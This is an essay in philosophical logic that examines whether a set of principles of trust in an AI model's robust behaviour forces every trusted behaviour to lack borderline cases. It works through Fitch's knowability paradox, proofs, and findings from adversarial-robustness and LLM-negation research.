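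Later results are mixed. Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, used an image generator to make small changes that alter what a picture shows. Robustly trained models performed very poorly on the altered pictures. They were also less accurate and less confident on training images that a small change could move into another class. But *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that a network can become fairly robust to both kinds of attack if it trains on them together, and that training on one after the other works less well. So a developer may not have to choose between the two kinds of error, at least on attacks the network trains against.

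#### Similar inputs with the same correct answer

The best defence of the principle is that two images with different true labels are not *relevantly* similar. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) builds this into its definition of an adversarial change, which requires the true label to stay the same.

Suppose again that people label inputs 0 to 5 on the ten-input line as 2s, and that two inputs are similar only if they differ by at most 1 and have the same correct label. Inputs 5 and 6 are then no longer similar, so a perfect model, which answers "2" on 0 to 5, is globally robust. The original model still fails at input 4, as it should, because input 5 is also a 2 and the model does not label it as one.

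*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) keeps the distance measure but lets the radius vary by input. If the best possible classifier gives the same label throughout some ball around an input, the model must do so too. The ball is large for a clear image and shrinks to nothing near a true boundary between classes.

Both proposals remove the conflict, but both depend on the correct answers, which a verifier does not have. Finding a better distance does not avoid this problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the correct labels if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different one. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With an aligned distance and one labelled example of each digit, one can classify any new image correctly by giving it the label of the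 nearest example.

However, the principle requires only a relation that never links inputs with different correct answers, not a distance that ranks every pair of images correctly. The relation could, for instance, link images that differ only by a slight change in brightness, which never turns a 1 into a 7. It may leave out many other harmless changes, but the requirement then covers fewer attacks. In practice, training can also make a model robust to more changes than the requirement covers. Tramèr and colleagues found that even models trained to resist changes of less than 0.1 per pixel missed more real changes of digit than an ordinary network did.

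#### An added "not"

One word can reverse the meaning of a question. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, inserted "not" into questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?", so that any city but Madrid would be a good answer. The eight language models they tested repeated between 37% and 71% of the answers that had originally been correct. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%.

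The models were more likely to repeat an answer the more confident they had been in it. If the similarity relation counts a question and its negation as similar, the proposal to limit the robustness requirement to confident answers requires the same answer to both in the cases where models already change their answers too rarely.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also finds that models do much worse on negated prompts, even though their internal activity changes in response to the negation. A specification of behaviour covers only what the models answer, so it cannot count this internal change in their favour.

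If similar prompts are those with the same meaning, the two questions about Spain are not similar, and the Robustness principle does not require the wrong answer. But it does not require the right one either. A model that answers "Madrid" to both questions can satisfy p → □p. To rule this out, one could add a second operator [n], which covers the negated versions of a question. With p for "answers Madrid", the requirement at the original question is

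p → [n]¬p.

A model needs to be robust to some changes and sensitive to others, and someone has to decide which changes belong in which group. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested how six models responded to changes in 50 programming problems. When they swapped a key word, such as "max" for "min", only 54% of the resulting programs no longer passed the original problem's tests. They count these programs as adapted, though some may have been faulty. When they instead deleted 90% of a problem's text, the models still solved the original problem in 85% of cases, often because the name of the required function revealed the task. They describe this second result both as healthy tolerance of noise and as a failure to notice missing information, which shows how hard it can be to classify a change.

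### Countermodels

Hornischer presents this principle as a minimal requirement of falsifiability. For the answer "7", it requires only that on some image, perhaps a clear 2 or a completely black picture, the model robustly does not answer "7". If there were no such image, one could hardly trust the model when it does answer "7". The principle allows the absence of that answer to be non-robust on other images. For example, the model might not answer "7" on an image halfway between a 1 and a 7, even though a slightly longer stroke would make it do so.

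Since E covers every state, the image can be completely unlike the one in question. On the ten-input line, the principle holds for p because □¬p is true on inputs 6 to 9, and it still holds without input 5.

The principle fails for a behaviour whose exceptions are isolated. Let q be a behaviour that the model shows on every input except 5. Then ¬q is true at 5, but □¬q is true nowhere, since the model shows q on inputs 4 and 6. Without input 5, the principle holds because there are no exceptions to q. It also holds if we keep 5 but remove 4 and 6, because input 5 is then similar only to itself, so q is robustly absent there. The principle therefore excludes only exceptions that are similar to inputs on which the model shows the behaviour.

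The falsifiability argument suits answers like "7", which *should* be absent from most inputs, but it suits safety behaviours much less well. Let φ be "keeps the password secret". If the model ever reveals the password, Countermodels requires that at some state it does so robustly, under any small change to the prompt. That would be a reason to trust the model less. A behaviour with a large, stable region of exceptions can therefore satisfy the principle, even though one with a single fragile exception fails it.

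The principle holds if φ has no exceptions, because ¬φ is then never true. One could defend the principle on this basis by saying that nobody should trust a model to keep a password if any prompt makes the model reveal it. But that standard requires a guarantee rather than trust, and nobody has such a guarantee for today's language models.

Hornischer suggests that we could also satisfy the principle by enlarging the set of states. If a state consists of a model and an input, then E covers other models too, and it is enough that some badly trained model robustly reveals the password. But φ → □φ must then also be valid for all those models, so to trust one model's behaviour, we would need every model in the set to be globally robust for that behaviour.

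On the fixed-distance reading, the objection has little effect because the Robustness principle already excludes q. The model shows q on input 4, but not robustly, because it doesn't show q on the similar input 5. *Countermodels* matters only on readings that allow a globally robust behaviour to have fragile exceptions.

Early research on adversarial examples left open whether the exceptions of real networks are isolated. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved an image steadily in a certain direction and found that the wrong answers filled continuous stretches. This was evidence against the hypothesis that adversarial images are scattered through the space of images "like the rational numbers among the reals", with one near every image but each occupying only a single point.

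Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested the hypothesis by adding random noise to adversarial images. They reasoned that isolated ones would be much less worrying, because an attacker would have to hit them exactly. Moving every image out of the region of wrong answers took noise considerably stronger than the change that had made it adversarial, so many exceptions lie in fairly dense regions. This makes Countermodels more plausible for these networks but does not establish it, because the test covered only 100 random changes per image, while □¬φ concerns every change within the limit.

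### Moore-closure

The last principle takes its name from sentences that the philosopher G. E. Moore made famous, such as "It is raining, but I do not know that it is raining." Such a sentence can be true, but the speaker can never know it, because knowing that it is raining would make the second half false.

With □ for "robustly", a Moore sentence has the form φ ∧ ¬□φ, which means that the model shows φ, but not robustly. With p for φ, this is true at input 4, but no Moore sentence can be robustly true. If □(φ ∧ ¬□φ) were true at some state, □φ would be true there, and by Factivity so would ¬□φ, which is a contradiction.

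Moore-closure concerns the dual Moore sentence, φ ∨ □¬φ. It is true when the model either shows φ already or cannot be tricked into it by a small change, so we can call it the no-trick sentence for φ. Its negation, ¬φ ∧ ¬□¬φ, means that the model does not show φ but a small change could make it do so. On the ten-input line, the no-trick sentence for p is false only at input 5, where the model does not answer "2" but would do so on input 4. If input 5 is removed, the sentence is true at every remaining input.

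Hornischer argues that trust in φ carries over to this sentence. If a small change can trick a model into answering "2", the model was not very certain of its original answer. To trust its answer "2", we need some reason to think it is hard to trick in this way, and the same reason supports trust in the no-trick sentence.

One can object that trust in a behaviour need only concern the cases where the model shows it. People who trust a smoke alarm when it sounds may have no opinion about how close it is to sounding when it is silent. Trusting the no-trick sentence is also a stronger commitment than believing it. If p ∨ □¬p is in T, the Robustness principle applies to it too, so wherever the model cannot be tricked, it must also be true that it cannot be tricked on any similar input. Someone might have good evidence that a model's "2" answers withstand small changes but no evidence about this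 further condition.

A defender can reply that the two halves of trust are harder to separate than the smoke alarm example suggests. If a small change to a photograph can make the model answer "2", undoing the change makes it stop answering "2". So the answer "2" on the altered photograph is not robust, which the Robustness principle already forbids. This reply works whenever the attacker can undo every change, and the check below makes it precise.

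The principle adds at most one new sentence to T for each trusted behaviour, because applying it again to a no-trick sentence gives an equivalent sentence. Let N be the no-trick sentence for φ. Its negation is a Moore sentence for ¬φ, which can never be robustly true, so □¬N is false everywhere. The no-trick sentence for N, which is N ∨ □¬N, is therefore equivalent to N.

### The four principles at a fixed distance

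On the fixed-distance reading, all four principles hold if T contains exactly the globally robust behaviours. Hornischer proves this in an appendix. Factivity holds because each input is at distance 0 from itself, and the Robustness principle holds by the definition of T. The other two follow from one observation, which uses the fact that the distance from s to s′ is the same as the distance from s′ to s:

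1. Take a φ in T and an input s on which the model does not show φ.
2. Suppose that some similar input s′ does show φ. Since φ is globally robust, the model shows φ on every input similar to s′.
3. Similarity is symmetric, so s is similar to s′ and the model shows φ on s. This contradicts the first step.
4. So no input similar to s shows φ, and □¬φ is true at s.

So wherever φ is absent, it is robustly absent. The Countermodels principle follows because s itself is an input where □¬φ is true. Moore-closure also follows, because at every input the model either shows φ or robustly does not, so φ ∨ □¬φ is true everywhere. A sentence that is true everywhere is globally robust and therefore belongs to T.

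On the full line, p is not in T. If we added it, p would satisfy Countermodels, but Moore-closure would also add p ∨ □¬p to T. This sentence is false only at input 5, so it has the same isolated exception as q and fails both Robustness and Countermodels. On the line without input 5, p belongs to T and meets all four principles, but p then has no borderline cases.

Hornischer supports the principles by noting that they are all true on the most straightforward reading of "robustly". This support is weak for Countermodels and Moore-closure. By the observation above, a behaviour in T is robust wherever it is present and robustly absent everywhere else, which makes it trivial. Any trivial behaviour satisfies both principles, as long as every state is similar to itself. Their truth on this reading therefore doesn't show whether they are reasonable for behaviours with borderline cases.

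### Similarity that runs one way

The third step of the argument fails if s′ can be similar to s without s being similar to s′. This asymmetry is common in practice. A blurred photograph is a shifted version of a sharp one, but not the other way round. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who can insert words into a prompt but cannot delete any.

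For a version of this on the ten-input line, suppose the numbers measure the noise in an input and an attacker can only add noise. Each input s below 9 is then similar only to itself and to s + 1, and input 9 is similar only to itself. Let r be a behaviour that the model shows on inputs 5 to 9.

- r is globally robust, since adding noise to an input from 5 to 9 never leads below 5.
- r is not trivial. Input 4 is similar to itself and to 5, so both ◇r and ◇¬r are true there.
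- Countermodels holds for r, because □¬r is true on inputs 0 to 3.
- Moore-closure fails. The no-trick sentence r ∨ □¬r is true on every input except 4. It is true at 3, but not robustly, because 4 is similar to 3. So it is not globally robust and does not belong to T.

The smoke alarm objection fully applies here. The attacker can trick the model into showing r at input 4, but can never make it stop showing r. The trick therefore doesn't threaten someone who relies on r when the model shows it.

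The set of inputs on which a globally robust behaviour occurs on this line is either empty or runs from some input k up to 9, which gives eleven possible sets. Whether the two principles hold depends on k.

| The model shows the behaviour on | Countermodels | No-trick sentence is false at | Moore-closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs or none | Holds | No input | Holds |
| 1 to 9 | Fails | 0 | Holds |
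| k to 9, for k from 2 to 9 | Holds | k − 1 | Fails |

Useful systems can behave like the second row, even though it may look like a quirk of the line's edge. Suppose an email filter flags a message whenever it contains a word from a blocklist, and a sender can add one word. Adding a word never removes a flag, so "flags the message" is globally robust, which is what one wants against spammers who pad their messages with harmless text. But adding a listed word gets any message flagged, so no message is robustly unflagged and Countermodels fails. This failure does not seem to count against trusting the filter to resist padding. It might count against trusting that a flagged message is spam, if someone had a reason to get other people's messages flagged.

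The varying radius from *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* also makes similarity one-way. If inputs 0 to 5 are the real 2s, the ball around input 4 contains 3, 4 and 5, while the ball around 5 contains only 5. So 5 is similar to 4, but not vice versa. Adjusting the radius to the truth was meant to rescue the Robustness principle, but it removes the symmetry that the check of the other two principles relies on.

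When attacks work in only one direction, such as inserting words, the defender has to reason in the opposite direction. As Zargarbashi and colleagues explain, the defender receives a prompt that may already contain inserted words and wants to know whether the original would have received the same answer. The defender must therefore check the inputs reachable by *deleting* words. Let □⁻φ mean "φ holds at every state from which an attacker could have reached this one". Then φ → □φ is valid exactly when ¬φ → □⁻¬φ is valid. For example, if an attacker can never remove a flag, a message that arrives without one did not have one before the attack.

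It follows that φ ∨ □⁻¬φ is true everywhere for any globally robust φ, whether or not similarity is symmetric. A principle that put this sentence into T instead of the no-trick sentence would be harmless, but it would no longer mean that the model cannot be tricked into φ. It would mean only that if the model does not show φ now, no earlier change can have taken φ away.

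## The proof that the four principles conflict

Factivity, Robustness, Countermodels and Moore-closure together imply that a trusted behaviour has no borderline cases. Hornischer proves this by replacing "known" with "robust" in an argument from an old debate about knowledge.

### Fitch's paradox of knowability

Verificationists hold that every truth could be known by somebody. In 1945 the logician Alonzo Church suggested a short argument against this view in an anonymous referee report on a paper by Frederic Fitch. Fitch published the argument in 1963, in *A logical analysis of some value concepts*, and credited the unnamed referee, who was identified only in 2005. The argument shows that if every truth *could* be known by somebody, then every truth *is* known by somebody at some time.

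Kp means "somebody at some time knows that p", and Pos p means "it is possible that p". We use Pos because ◇ already has another meaning here. The knowability principle is p → Pos Kp, for every statement p. Let p be the statement that an even number of sparrows sat on a certain roof at noon on some day in 1850, and suppose that p is true but nobody ever finds this out.

1. The statement p ∧ ¬Kp is true.
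2. By the knowability principle, it is possible that somebody knows p ∧ ¬Kp.
3. Whoever knows a conjunction knows both halves, so this person would know p and would also know ¬Kp.
4. People can know only what is true, so ¬Kp would be true. But this person knows p, so Kp would be true as well.
5. That is a contradiction, so nobody could know p ∧ ¬Kp. This conflicts with step 2.

So if the knowability principle is right, there are no unknown facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), philosophers still disagree about whether the proof goes wrong, and where. Williamson thinks it is sound and calls the result an embarrassment to verificationists, not a paradox. In *Unknowable Truths*, Goodsell, Hawthorne and Yli-Vakkuri (2024) restate the argument in the logic Church favoured and find that it is not decisive.

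Fitch used the result for a different purpose. He wanted to define what is valuable to a person as, roughly, what the person would desire if they knew some relevant truth. Truths that nobody can know spoil this definition, so he limited it to knowable truths.

The argument requires only that knowledge is factive (step 4) and distributes over "and" (step 3). Fan (2026) points out in *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* that the argument therefore works for any operator with these two properties. "Robustly" has both if it means "at every similar state".

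### From knowledge to robustness

Hornischer translates the argument as follows.

| Fitch's argument | Robustness |
|---|---|
| p, any statement | ¬φ, the absence of a trusted behaviour φ |
| Kp: somebody knows that p | □¬φ: φ is robustly absent |
| Pos: it is possible that | E: at some state |
| Knowability: p → Pos Kp | Countermodels: ¬φ → E□¬φ |
| An unknown truth: p ∧ ¬Kp | An absence that is not robust: ¬φ ∧ ¬□¬φ |
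| Conclusion: p → Kp | Conclusion: ¬φ → □¬φ |

The knowability principle covers every statement, including p ∧ ¬Kp. Countermodels covers only the behaviours in T, so we can apply it to ¬φ ∧ ¬□¬φ only if the negation of that sentence is in T. Moore-closure ensures that this negation, the no-trick sentence φ ∨ □¬φ, is in T.

The theorem does not assume any particular meaning for □. It starts from a set of laws, which one can think of as the sentences that are true at every state, and asks only that they satisfy four axioms:

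- A1: Every tautology of classical logic is a law. If φ and φ → ψ are laws, so is ψ.
- A2: □(φ ∧ ψ) → (□φ ∧ □ψ) is a law. If φ ↔ ψ is a law, so is □φ ↔ □ψ.
- A3: If φ is a law, so is Aφ. If φ → ψ is a law, so is Eφ → Eψ.
- A4: No contradiction is a law.

These axioms are weak. For example, they do not let one infer □(φ ∧ ψ) from □φ and □ψ, an inference that fails when "robustly" means "with high probability".

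### Theorem 2

The theorem is that if the laws satisfy A1 to A4 and the four principles hold, then ◇φ ↔ □φ is a law for every φ in T. To prove this, let φ be any member of T and let N be its no-trick sentence, φ ∨ □¬φ.

| Line | Law | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬N → E□¬N | N is in T (Moore-closure), so Countermodels applies to it |
| 2 | □¬N → □(¬φ ∧ ¬□¬φ) | ¬N is equivalent to ¬φ ∧ ¬□¬φ (A1), and □ treats equivalent sentences alike (A2) |
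| 3 | □¬N → (□¬φ ∧ □¬□¬φ) | Line 2, since □ distributes over "and" (A2) |
| 4 | □¬□¬φ → ¬□¬φ | Factivity |
| 5 | ¬□¬N | By lines 3 and 4, □¬N would imply both □¬φ and ¬□¬φ (A1) |
| 6 | ¬E□¬N | Line 5 is a law, so it holds at every state (A3) |
| 7 | φ ∨ □¬φ | By lines 1 and 6, N cannot be false (A1) |
| 8 | ◇φ → φ | Line 7, since ◇φ is short for ¬□¬φ (A1) |
| 9 | φ → □φ | Robustness |
| 10 | ◇φ → □φ | Lines 8 and 9 (A1) |
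| 11 | □φ → ◇φ | Factivity gives □φ → φ and, applied to ¬φ, also φ → ◇φ (A1) |
| 12 | ◇φ ↔ □φ | Lines 10 and 11 (A1) |

If T contains a sentence equivalent to N instead of N itself, we can use A2 and the second half of A3 to replace one with the other in line 1. The derivation never uses A4, which only excludes an inconsistent set of laws that contains every sentence.

The main step is line 5, which holds for any behaviour of any model, trusted or not, because ¬N is a Moore sentence and can never be robustly true. Countermodels can therefore hold for N only if N is never false, which means that φ is robustly absent wherever it is absent. By the Robustness principle, φ is also robustly present wherever it is present, so there are no borderline cases.

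The proof needs only the second sentence of the weaker form of Factivity, which consists of □◇φ → ◇φ and □φ → ◇φ for φ in T. Suppose □¬N were true at some state. By line 3, □¬φ would be true there, and N would be true as well, because □¬φ is one half of N. The Robustness principle applies to N, so □N would also be true, and the model would robustly show both N and ¬N. The second sentence, applied to N, forbids this. The theorem therefore covers every reading that satisfies the axioms and on which no trusted behaviour is both robustly present and robustly absent at the same state. The bank's loan model violates the first sentence, □◇φ → ◇φ, but the theorem still applies to it.

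The conflict requires all four principles. On the line where an attacker can only add noise, each input is similar to itself and the next one. For each principle, we can choose which inputs show the behaviour so that this principle fails, the other three hold, and the behaviour has a borderline case.

| The model shows the behaviour on | Principle that fails | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Robustness | 4 |
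| 1 to 9 | Countermodels | 0 |
| 5 to 9 | Moore-closure | 4 |

Only Factivity fails if we return to the original line and give □φ the unnatural reading "at least one similar input shows φ". The other three principles then hold for "answers 2", but ◇p and □p differ at inputs 4 and 5.

### What triviality means

The conclusion ◇φ ↔ □φ means that at every state, either all similar states show φ or none do. The stronger conclusion in Theorem 1, that the model shows φ everywhere or nowhere, also requires a chain of similar states linking any two inputs. For example, if input 5 is removed, "answers 2" is trivial in the sense of Theorem 2, but the model still distinguishes inputs 0 to 4 from inputs 6 to 9.

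"Trivial" is slightly unfair, because even a perfect model has no borderline cases if inputs with different correct answers never count as similar.

A behaviour with borderline cases can also be useful. On the full line, either □p or □¬p is true at eight of the ten inputs, and a verifier could certify each of them. The answer at input 4 is correct even though it is not robust. The theorem proves only that such a behaviour cannot belong to a set T that satisfies all four principles. It does not determine which principle to reject, and an empty T satisfies all four.

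As of December 2026, there seems to be no published reply to the theorem. Hornischer suggests looking to the solutions to Fitch's paradox for a way to resolve the conflict, but does not work out any of them for robustness.

### Restricting the principles

Michael Dummett, whose view of truth Fitch's argument threatens, replied in 2001 that the knowability principle should cover only basic statements. Because p ∧ ¬Kp is compound, the principle would not apply to it. Neil Tennant had proposed a weaker restriction in 1997, which exempts only statements that nobody could know without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports critics' objection that such restrictions have no justification except that they avoid the paradox. Dummett's also exempts many compound statements that people can plainly know.

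Williamson tried to revive the paradox within Tennant's restriction. Let p be "there is a piece of Roman pottery at that spot", and let n be the number of books now on a certain desk. Consider the statement "p, and if anybody ever knows p, then n is even". If p is true and nobody ever knows it, the whole statement is true, because the condition in its second half is never met. Anybody who knew the statement would know p, so n would be even. If the statement is knowable, then n could be even, and since n is a fixed number, it is even. The same argument with "odd" shows that n is also odd. Tennant answered that if n is odd, nobody could consistently know the "even" version, so his restriction exempts it.

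This difficulty does not carry over to robustness. The restricted knowability principle still covers every statement it does not exempt, whereas T contains only the statements somebody trusts and the no-trick sentences that Moore-closure adds.

A simple counterpart to Dummett's restriction is to allow only sentences without □ into T. There is also an independent reason for it, since people usually rely on a model's answers and not on claims about how those answers would vary. Moore-closure then no longer holds in general, because φ ∨ □¬φ contains □ and need not be equivalent to any sentence without it. On the noise line, the behaviour shown on inputs 5 to 9 can be in T, with a borderline case at 4.

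But this restriction does not help the fixed-distance reading, because Theorem 1 does not use Moore-closure. It needs only p → □p for a trusted p, and "answers 2" contains no □. Disconnected inputs don't change this, since the Robustness principle alone rules out borderline cases whenever similarity is symmetric and □ means "at every similar state". Restricting T therefore helps only if similarity is not symmetric or □ has some other meaning.

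The repair based on Tennant's idea seems better motivated. It keeps N in T but exempts it from Countermodels, because no state could make N robustly false. The falsifiability argument for Countermodels does not require an image on which the model is *robustly easy to trick*.

The email filter with a blocklist shows that this can work. Suppose a sender can still add one word to any unsigned message, but nobody can alter a message that carries a digital signature. "Flags the message" is still robust, and it is now robustly absent from a signed message with no listed word, so it satisfies Countermodels. Its no-trick sentence is true of all flagged and all signed messages, and adding a word never makes it false, so it is also robust. The only principle that fails is Countermodels, when applied to the no-trick sentence. The filter still has borderline cases, which are the unsigned messages it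 does not flag.

The exemption must rest on logic alone. If it applied to every behaviour that this particular model never robustly lacks, Countermodels would be trivially true, because every remaining behaviour would be robustly absent somewhere, which is all the principle requires.

Fan makes a related proposal about knowledge, that the knowability principle can cover two propositions without covering their conjunction. Finite minds may be able to grasp p and ¬Kp separately as things to know, but they cannot coherently grasp the conjunction that way. Fan uses a three-state model to show that all truths in such a restricted domain can be knowable while some remain unknown. The counterpart for robustness is to drop Moore-closure, but Fan's reason for the restriction does not transfer, because a no-trick sentence is coherent as an object of trust. Keeping it out of T requires a different reason,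 such as the smoke alarm objection.

### Actual truths

Dorothy Edgington proposed in 1985 that the knowability principle should concern what is *actually* true. On her version, if p is actually true, then in some possible situation somebody knows that p is true in *our* situation. People in another situation could know that the number of sparrows here was even and that nobody here ever found out. This involves no contradiction, because the people who know are in a different situation from the people who never found out.

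Williamson raised two objections. First, if "actually p" is true, it is true in every possible situation, so the new principle concerns only necessary truths and leaves out the contingent ones that verificationists also care about. Second, it is unclear how people in a merely possible situation could think about ours in particular, because their word "actually" refers to their own situation and no causal link connects them to us.

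For robustness, we can write @₅¬p for "the model does not answer '2' on input 5". The new version of Countermodels would require that if p is absent on input 5, then @₅¬p is robustly true at some state. Williamson's worry about thinkers does not apply here, since an outside observer can name input 5. But the other objection defeats the proposal, because @₅¬p has the same truth value at every state, so if it is true at all, it is true at every similar state. The new principle therefore avoids the theorem because it holds trivially for every behaviour of every model, including those that a good principle of falsifiability should exclude.

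### Other logics

In intuitionistic logic, which ties truth to proof, ¬¬p does not imply p. Williamson observed in 1982 that Fitch's argument then establishes only p → ¬¬Kp. An intuitionist can accept that no truth is unknown and still deny that all truths are known, because the two claims are not intuitionistically equivalent. *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic* (2014) goes further and calls the paradox a pseudo-problem that exists only from a classical standpoint. Critics reply that even the weaker conclusion implies ¬Kp → ¬p, so if nobody ever learns that the number of sparrows was even, then the number was not even, which is hard to believe.

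An intuitionist would stop the proof of Theorem 2 at line 7, with ¬¬N instead of N. But ¬¬N already rules out any state where φ is absent without being robustly absent, such as input 5 for "answers 2". Switching to intuitionistic logic therefore blocks the proof of ◇φ ↔ □φ but still doesn't allow the borderline cases that people find. Intuitionistic logic might suit a different notion, "a verifier has *proved* that φ is robust", since verifiers sometimes run out of time with neither a proof nor a counterexample. However, that notion describes our evidence about the model rather than the model's behaviour.

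Paraconsistent logics tolerate some contradictions. JC Beall argued in 2000 that Kp ∧ ¬Kp is sometimes true, citing the sentence "This sentence is unknown", which one can apparently prove to be both known and unknown. Nothing comparable supports a contradiction about robustness. On the ordinary reading, □¬φ ∧ ¬□¬φ would be true only if no similar input showed φ and some similar input did. Hornischer's language also has no self-referential sentences like the one Beall cited.

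Hornischer also mentions relevant logics, in which the premises of an inference must bear on its conclusion. These logics have some connection to AI, since Hornischer and Franz Berto have interpreted them in terms of dynamical systems, including neural networks. It is still an open question whether such a logic would block the proof for a good reason.

### Absences that nobody can explain

Because the proof does not depend on what □ means, Hornischer also applies it to explanation. Let □φ mean "we can explain why the model shows φ here", and let T contain each behaviour that we can explain whenever it occurs. Factivity requires explanations to be correct, since nobody can correctly explain why a model answered "2" if it did not. The Robustness principle is true by the definition of T. Moore-closure follows if □φ → □□φ is a law, meaning that whenever we can explain φ, we can also explain why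 we can explain it. Hornischer finds this plausible because we can point to the explanation.

On this reading, Triviality would mean that whenever we cannot explain why the model does *not* show some behaviour in T, we can explain why it does. That is absurd, so Countermodels must fail. This means that some explainable behaviour must be absent on some input, although nobody could explain its absence on any input.

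Line 5 of the proof identifies a behaviour whose absence cannot be explained. Suppose a bank can explain every rejection by its loan model by pointing to a failed check, but cannot explain some of the approvals. The no-trick sentence for "rejects" means "the model rejects this applicant, or we can explain why it does not". This sentence is false for an approval that nobody can explain. To explain the absence of the behaviour it describes, the bank would have to explain, among other things, why the model did not reject the applicant, which it cannot do. The theorem does not show that the absence of an ordinary behaviour, such as a rejection, is always inexplicable.

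One can also doubt the assumptions. □φ → □□φ is questionable because pointing to an explanation shows *that* we have one but doesn't explain *why* we can have one. A2 requires that if we can explain a sentence, we can explain every logically equivalent sentence. But "the model answers 2" is equivalent to "the model answers 2, and it either answers 3 or does not", and a good explanation of the first may not mention 3. For explanations, Hornischer suggests truthmaker semantics, in which whatever makes a sentence true must contain exactly the relevant information. Such a semantics can distinguish between logically equivalent sentences. If □ does so too, A2 fails and the proof no longer applies.

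## Robustness within some distance, however small

Theorem 1 depends on using the same ε everywhere. This is a lot to ask near a decision boundary, where even an excellent model has to change its answer. Hornischer therefore considers a weaker reading, on which the distance may depend on the input:

M, s ⊨ □φ if and only if there is some ε > 0 such that M, s′ ⊨ φ for every input s′ with d(s, s′) < ε.

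The ten-input line can't test this reading, because with ε = 0.5 each input is similar only to itself, so every behaviour would count as robust. The test needs inputs that can be arbitrarily close together, so let the inputs be all the real numbers from 0 to 9. The model answers "2" on every input below 4.5 and gives some other answer from 4.5 upwards. As before, p is "answers 2".

At input 3, p is robust because the model answers "2" on every input less than 1.5 away. At 4.4, ε can be at most 0.1, and at 4.499 at most 0.001. But every input below 4.5 is some positive distance from it, so p → □p is valid, even though the inputs are connected and the model does not answer "2" everywhere. The chain in the proof of Theorem 1 no longer reaches the other side of 4.5. If each step covers half the remaining distance, the chain runs from 0 to 2.25, 3.375, 3.9375 and so on, always staying below 4.5.

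### Open sets and boundaries

A set of inputs is open if, for every input in it, there is some ε > 0 such that all inputs closer than ε to it are also in the set. For example, the inputs below 4.5 form an open set, but the inputs from 4.5 upwards do not, because there are smaller numbers within any positive distance of 4.5.

The interior of a set is the largest open set inside it. An input is on the boundary of a set if there are both members and non-members of the set within every distance of it, however small. The boundary of the set of inputs below 4.5 contains only the input 4.5.

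Let ‖φ‖ be the set of inputs on which the model shows φ. Then □φ is true exactly on the interior of ‖φ‖. The sentence φ → □φ is valid exactly when every input in ‖φ‖ lies in that interior, that is, when ‖φ‖ is open. The globally robust behaviours are therefore exactly those the model shows on an open set of inputs. In a connected space, a fixed distance allows global robustness only on the empty set and the whole space, but infinitely many sets qualify when any positive distance, however small, is enough.

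Hornischer points out a further advantage, which is that the usual ways of measuring distance all give the same open sets. For two images with 784 pixels, the straight-line distance is at least as large as the largest change in any one pixel, and at most √784 = 28 times as large. If an answer survives all changes with a straight-line distance below ε, it also survives all changes of less than ε/28 per pixel. The value of ε depends on the measure, but whether there is one does not. (The number of altered pixels, which Hornischer lists among the common measures, is an exception. Two different images differ in at least one pixel, so with ε = 1 every image is similar only to itself.)

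The laws of □ change as well. □φ → □□φ, which failed on the ten-input line, is now valid, because the interior of a set is itself open. But φ → □◇φ can fail. At input 4.5, ¬p is true. At inputs just below 4.5, such as 4.499, p is robust, so ◇¬p is false. There are such inputs within any distance of 4.5, so □◇¬p is false at 4.5. The distance between 4.5 and 4.499 is the same in both directions, but the ε that works for 4.499 is too small to reach 4.5. The argument that every globally robust behaviour is trivial at a fixed distance relied on symmetry, so it does not apply to the new reading.

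### Where Countermodels fails

Let T again contain exactly the globally robust behaviours. Factivity and the Robustness principle hold for the same reasons as at a fixed distance. Moore-closure holds too. If φ is in T, its no-trick sentence φ ∨ □¬φ is true on ‖φ‖ and on the interior of the remaining inputs. Both sets are open, so their union is open and the no-trick sentence is also in T.

Since p is in T and has a borderline case at 4.5, Theorem 2 implies that Countermodels, the principle that a trusted behaviour which is ever absent is robustly absent somewhere, fails. p itself satisfies the principle, because the model robustly does not answer "2" on input 7. But the no-trick sentence N, defined as p ∨ □¬p, violates it. N is true below 4.5 because p is true there, and true above 4.5 because □¬p is true there, so it is false only at 4.5. To be robustly false at 4.5, N would have to be false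 throughout some interval around it, so N is robustly false nowhere.

The same happens for every globally robust φ whose set has a boundary. The no-trick sentence is false exactly on the boundary of ‖φ‖, and the boundary of an open set contains no open region. This is because within any distance of a boundary point, however small, there is an input that belongs to ‖φ‖. Since ‖φ‖ is open, that input is surrounded by members of ‖φ‖ and so cannot lie on the boundary.

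Giving up Countermodels is a small loss here. Hornischer describes N as generically true, meaning true on an open set with members arbitrarily close to every input. The exemption modelled on Tennant's reply to Fitch also applies to N, because no state could make N robustly false.

Hornischer notes that one can instead keep Countermodels by allowing only *regular* open sets. An open set is regular if adding its boundary and then taking the interior gives back the original set. The set of inputs below 4.5 is regular, but the set of inputs on which N is true is not, because adding its boundary, 4.5, gives the whole line. N is then no longer in T, so Moore-closure fails instead. The restriction has some merit because it excludes behaviours with isolated exceptions, which also caused trouble for Countermodels on the ten-input line.

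Two formulas show exactly how much the new reading gains. Harding and Shapirovsky (2026), in *On Modal Logics of Connectedness in Metric Spaces*, study a language that has operators for both readings. Let □ᵣ and ◇ᵣ be the operators for a fixed distance r, and keep □ and ◇ for "some distance, however small". If chains of steps shorter than r link all the inputs, the following is valid:

Ep ∧ E¬p → E(p ∧ ◇ᵣ¬p).

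This is Theorem 1 in one line. If the model shows p on some inputs but not on all, then on some input it shows p without showing it robustly. For the new reading, a connected space guarantees only

Ep ∧ E¬p → E(◇p ∧ ◇¬p).

There must still be a borderline case, but the model may show ¬p there instead of p. Whichever it shows is not robust, so p and ¬p cannot both be globally robust unless one of them never occurs. A digit classifier that gives every image in a connected space exactly one label, and uses at least two labels, therefore cannot be globally robust for all ten answers, even on this weak reading.

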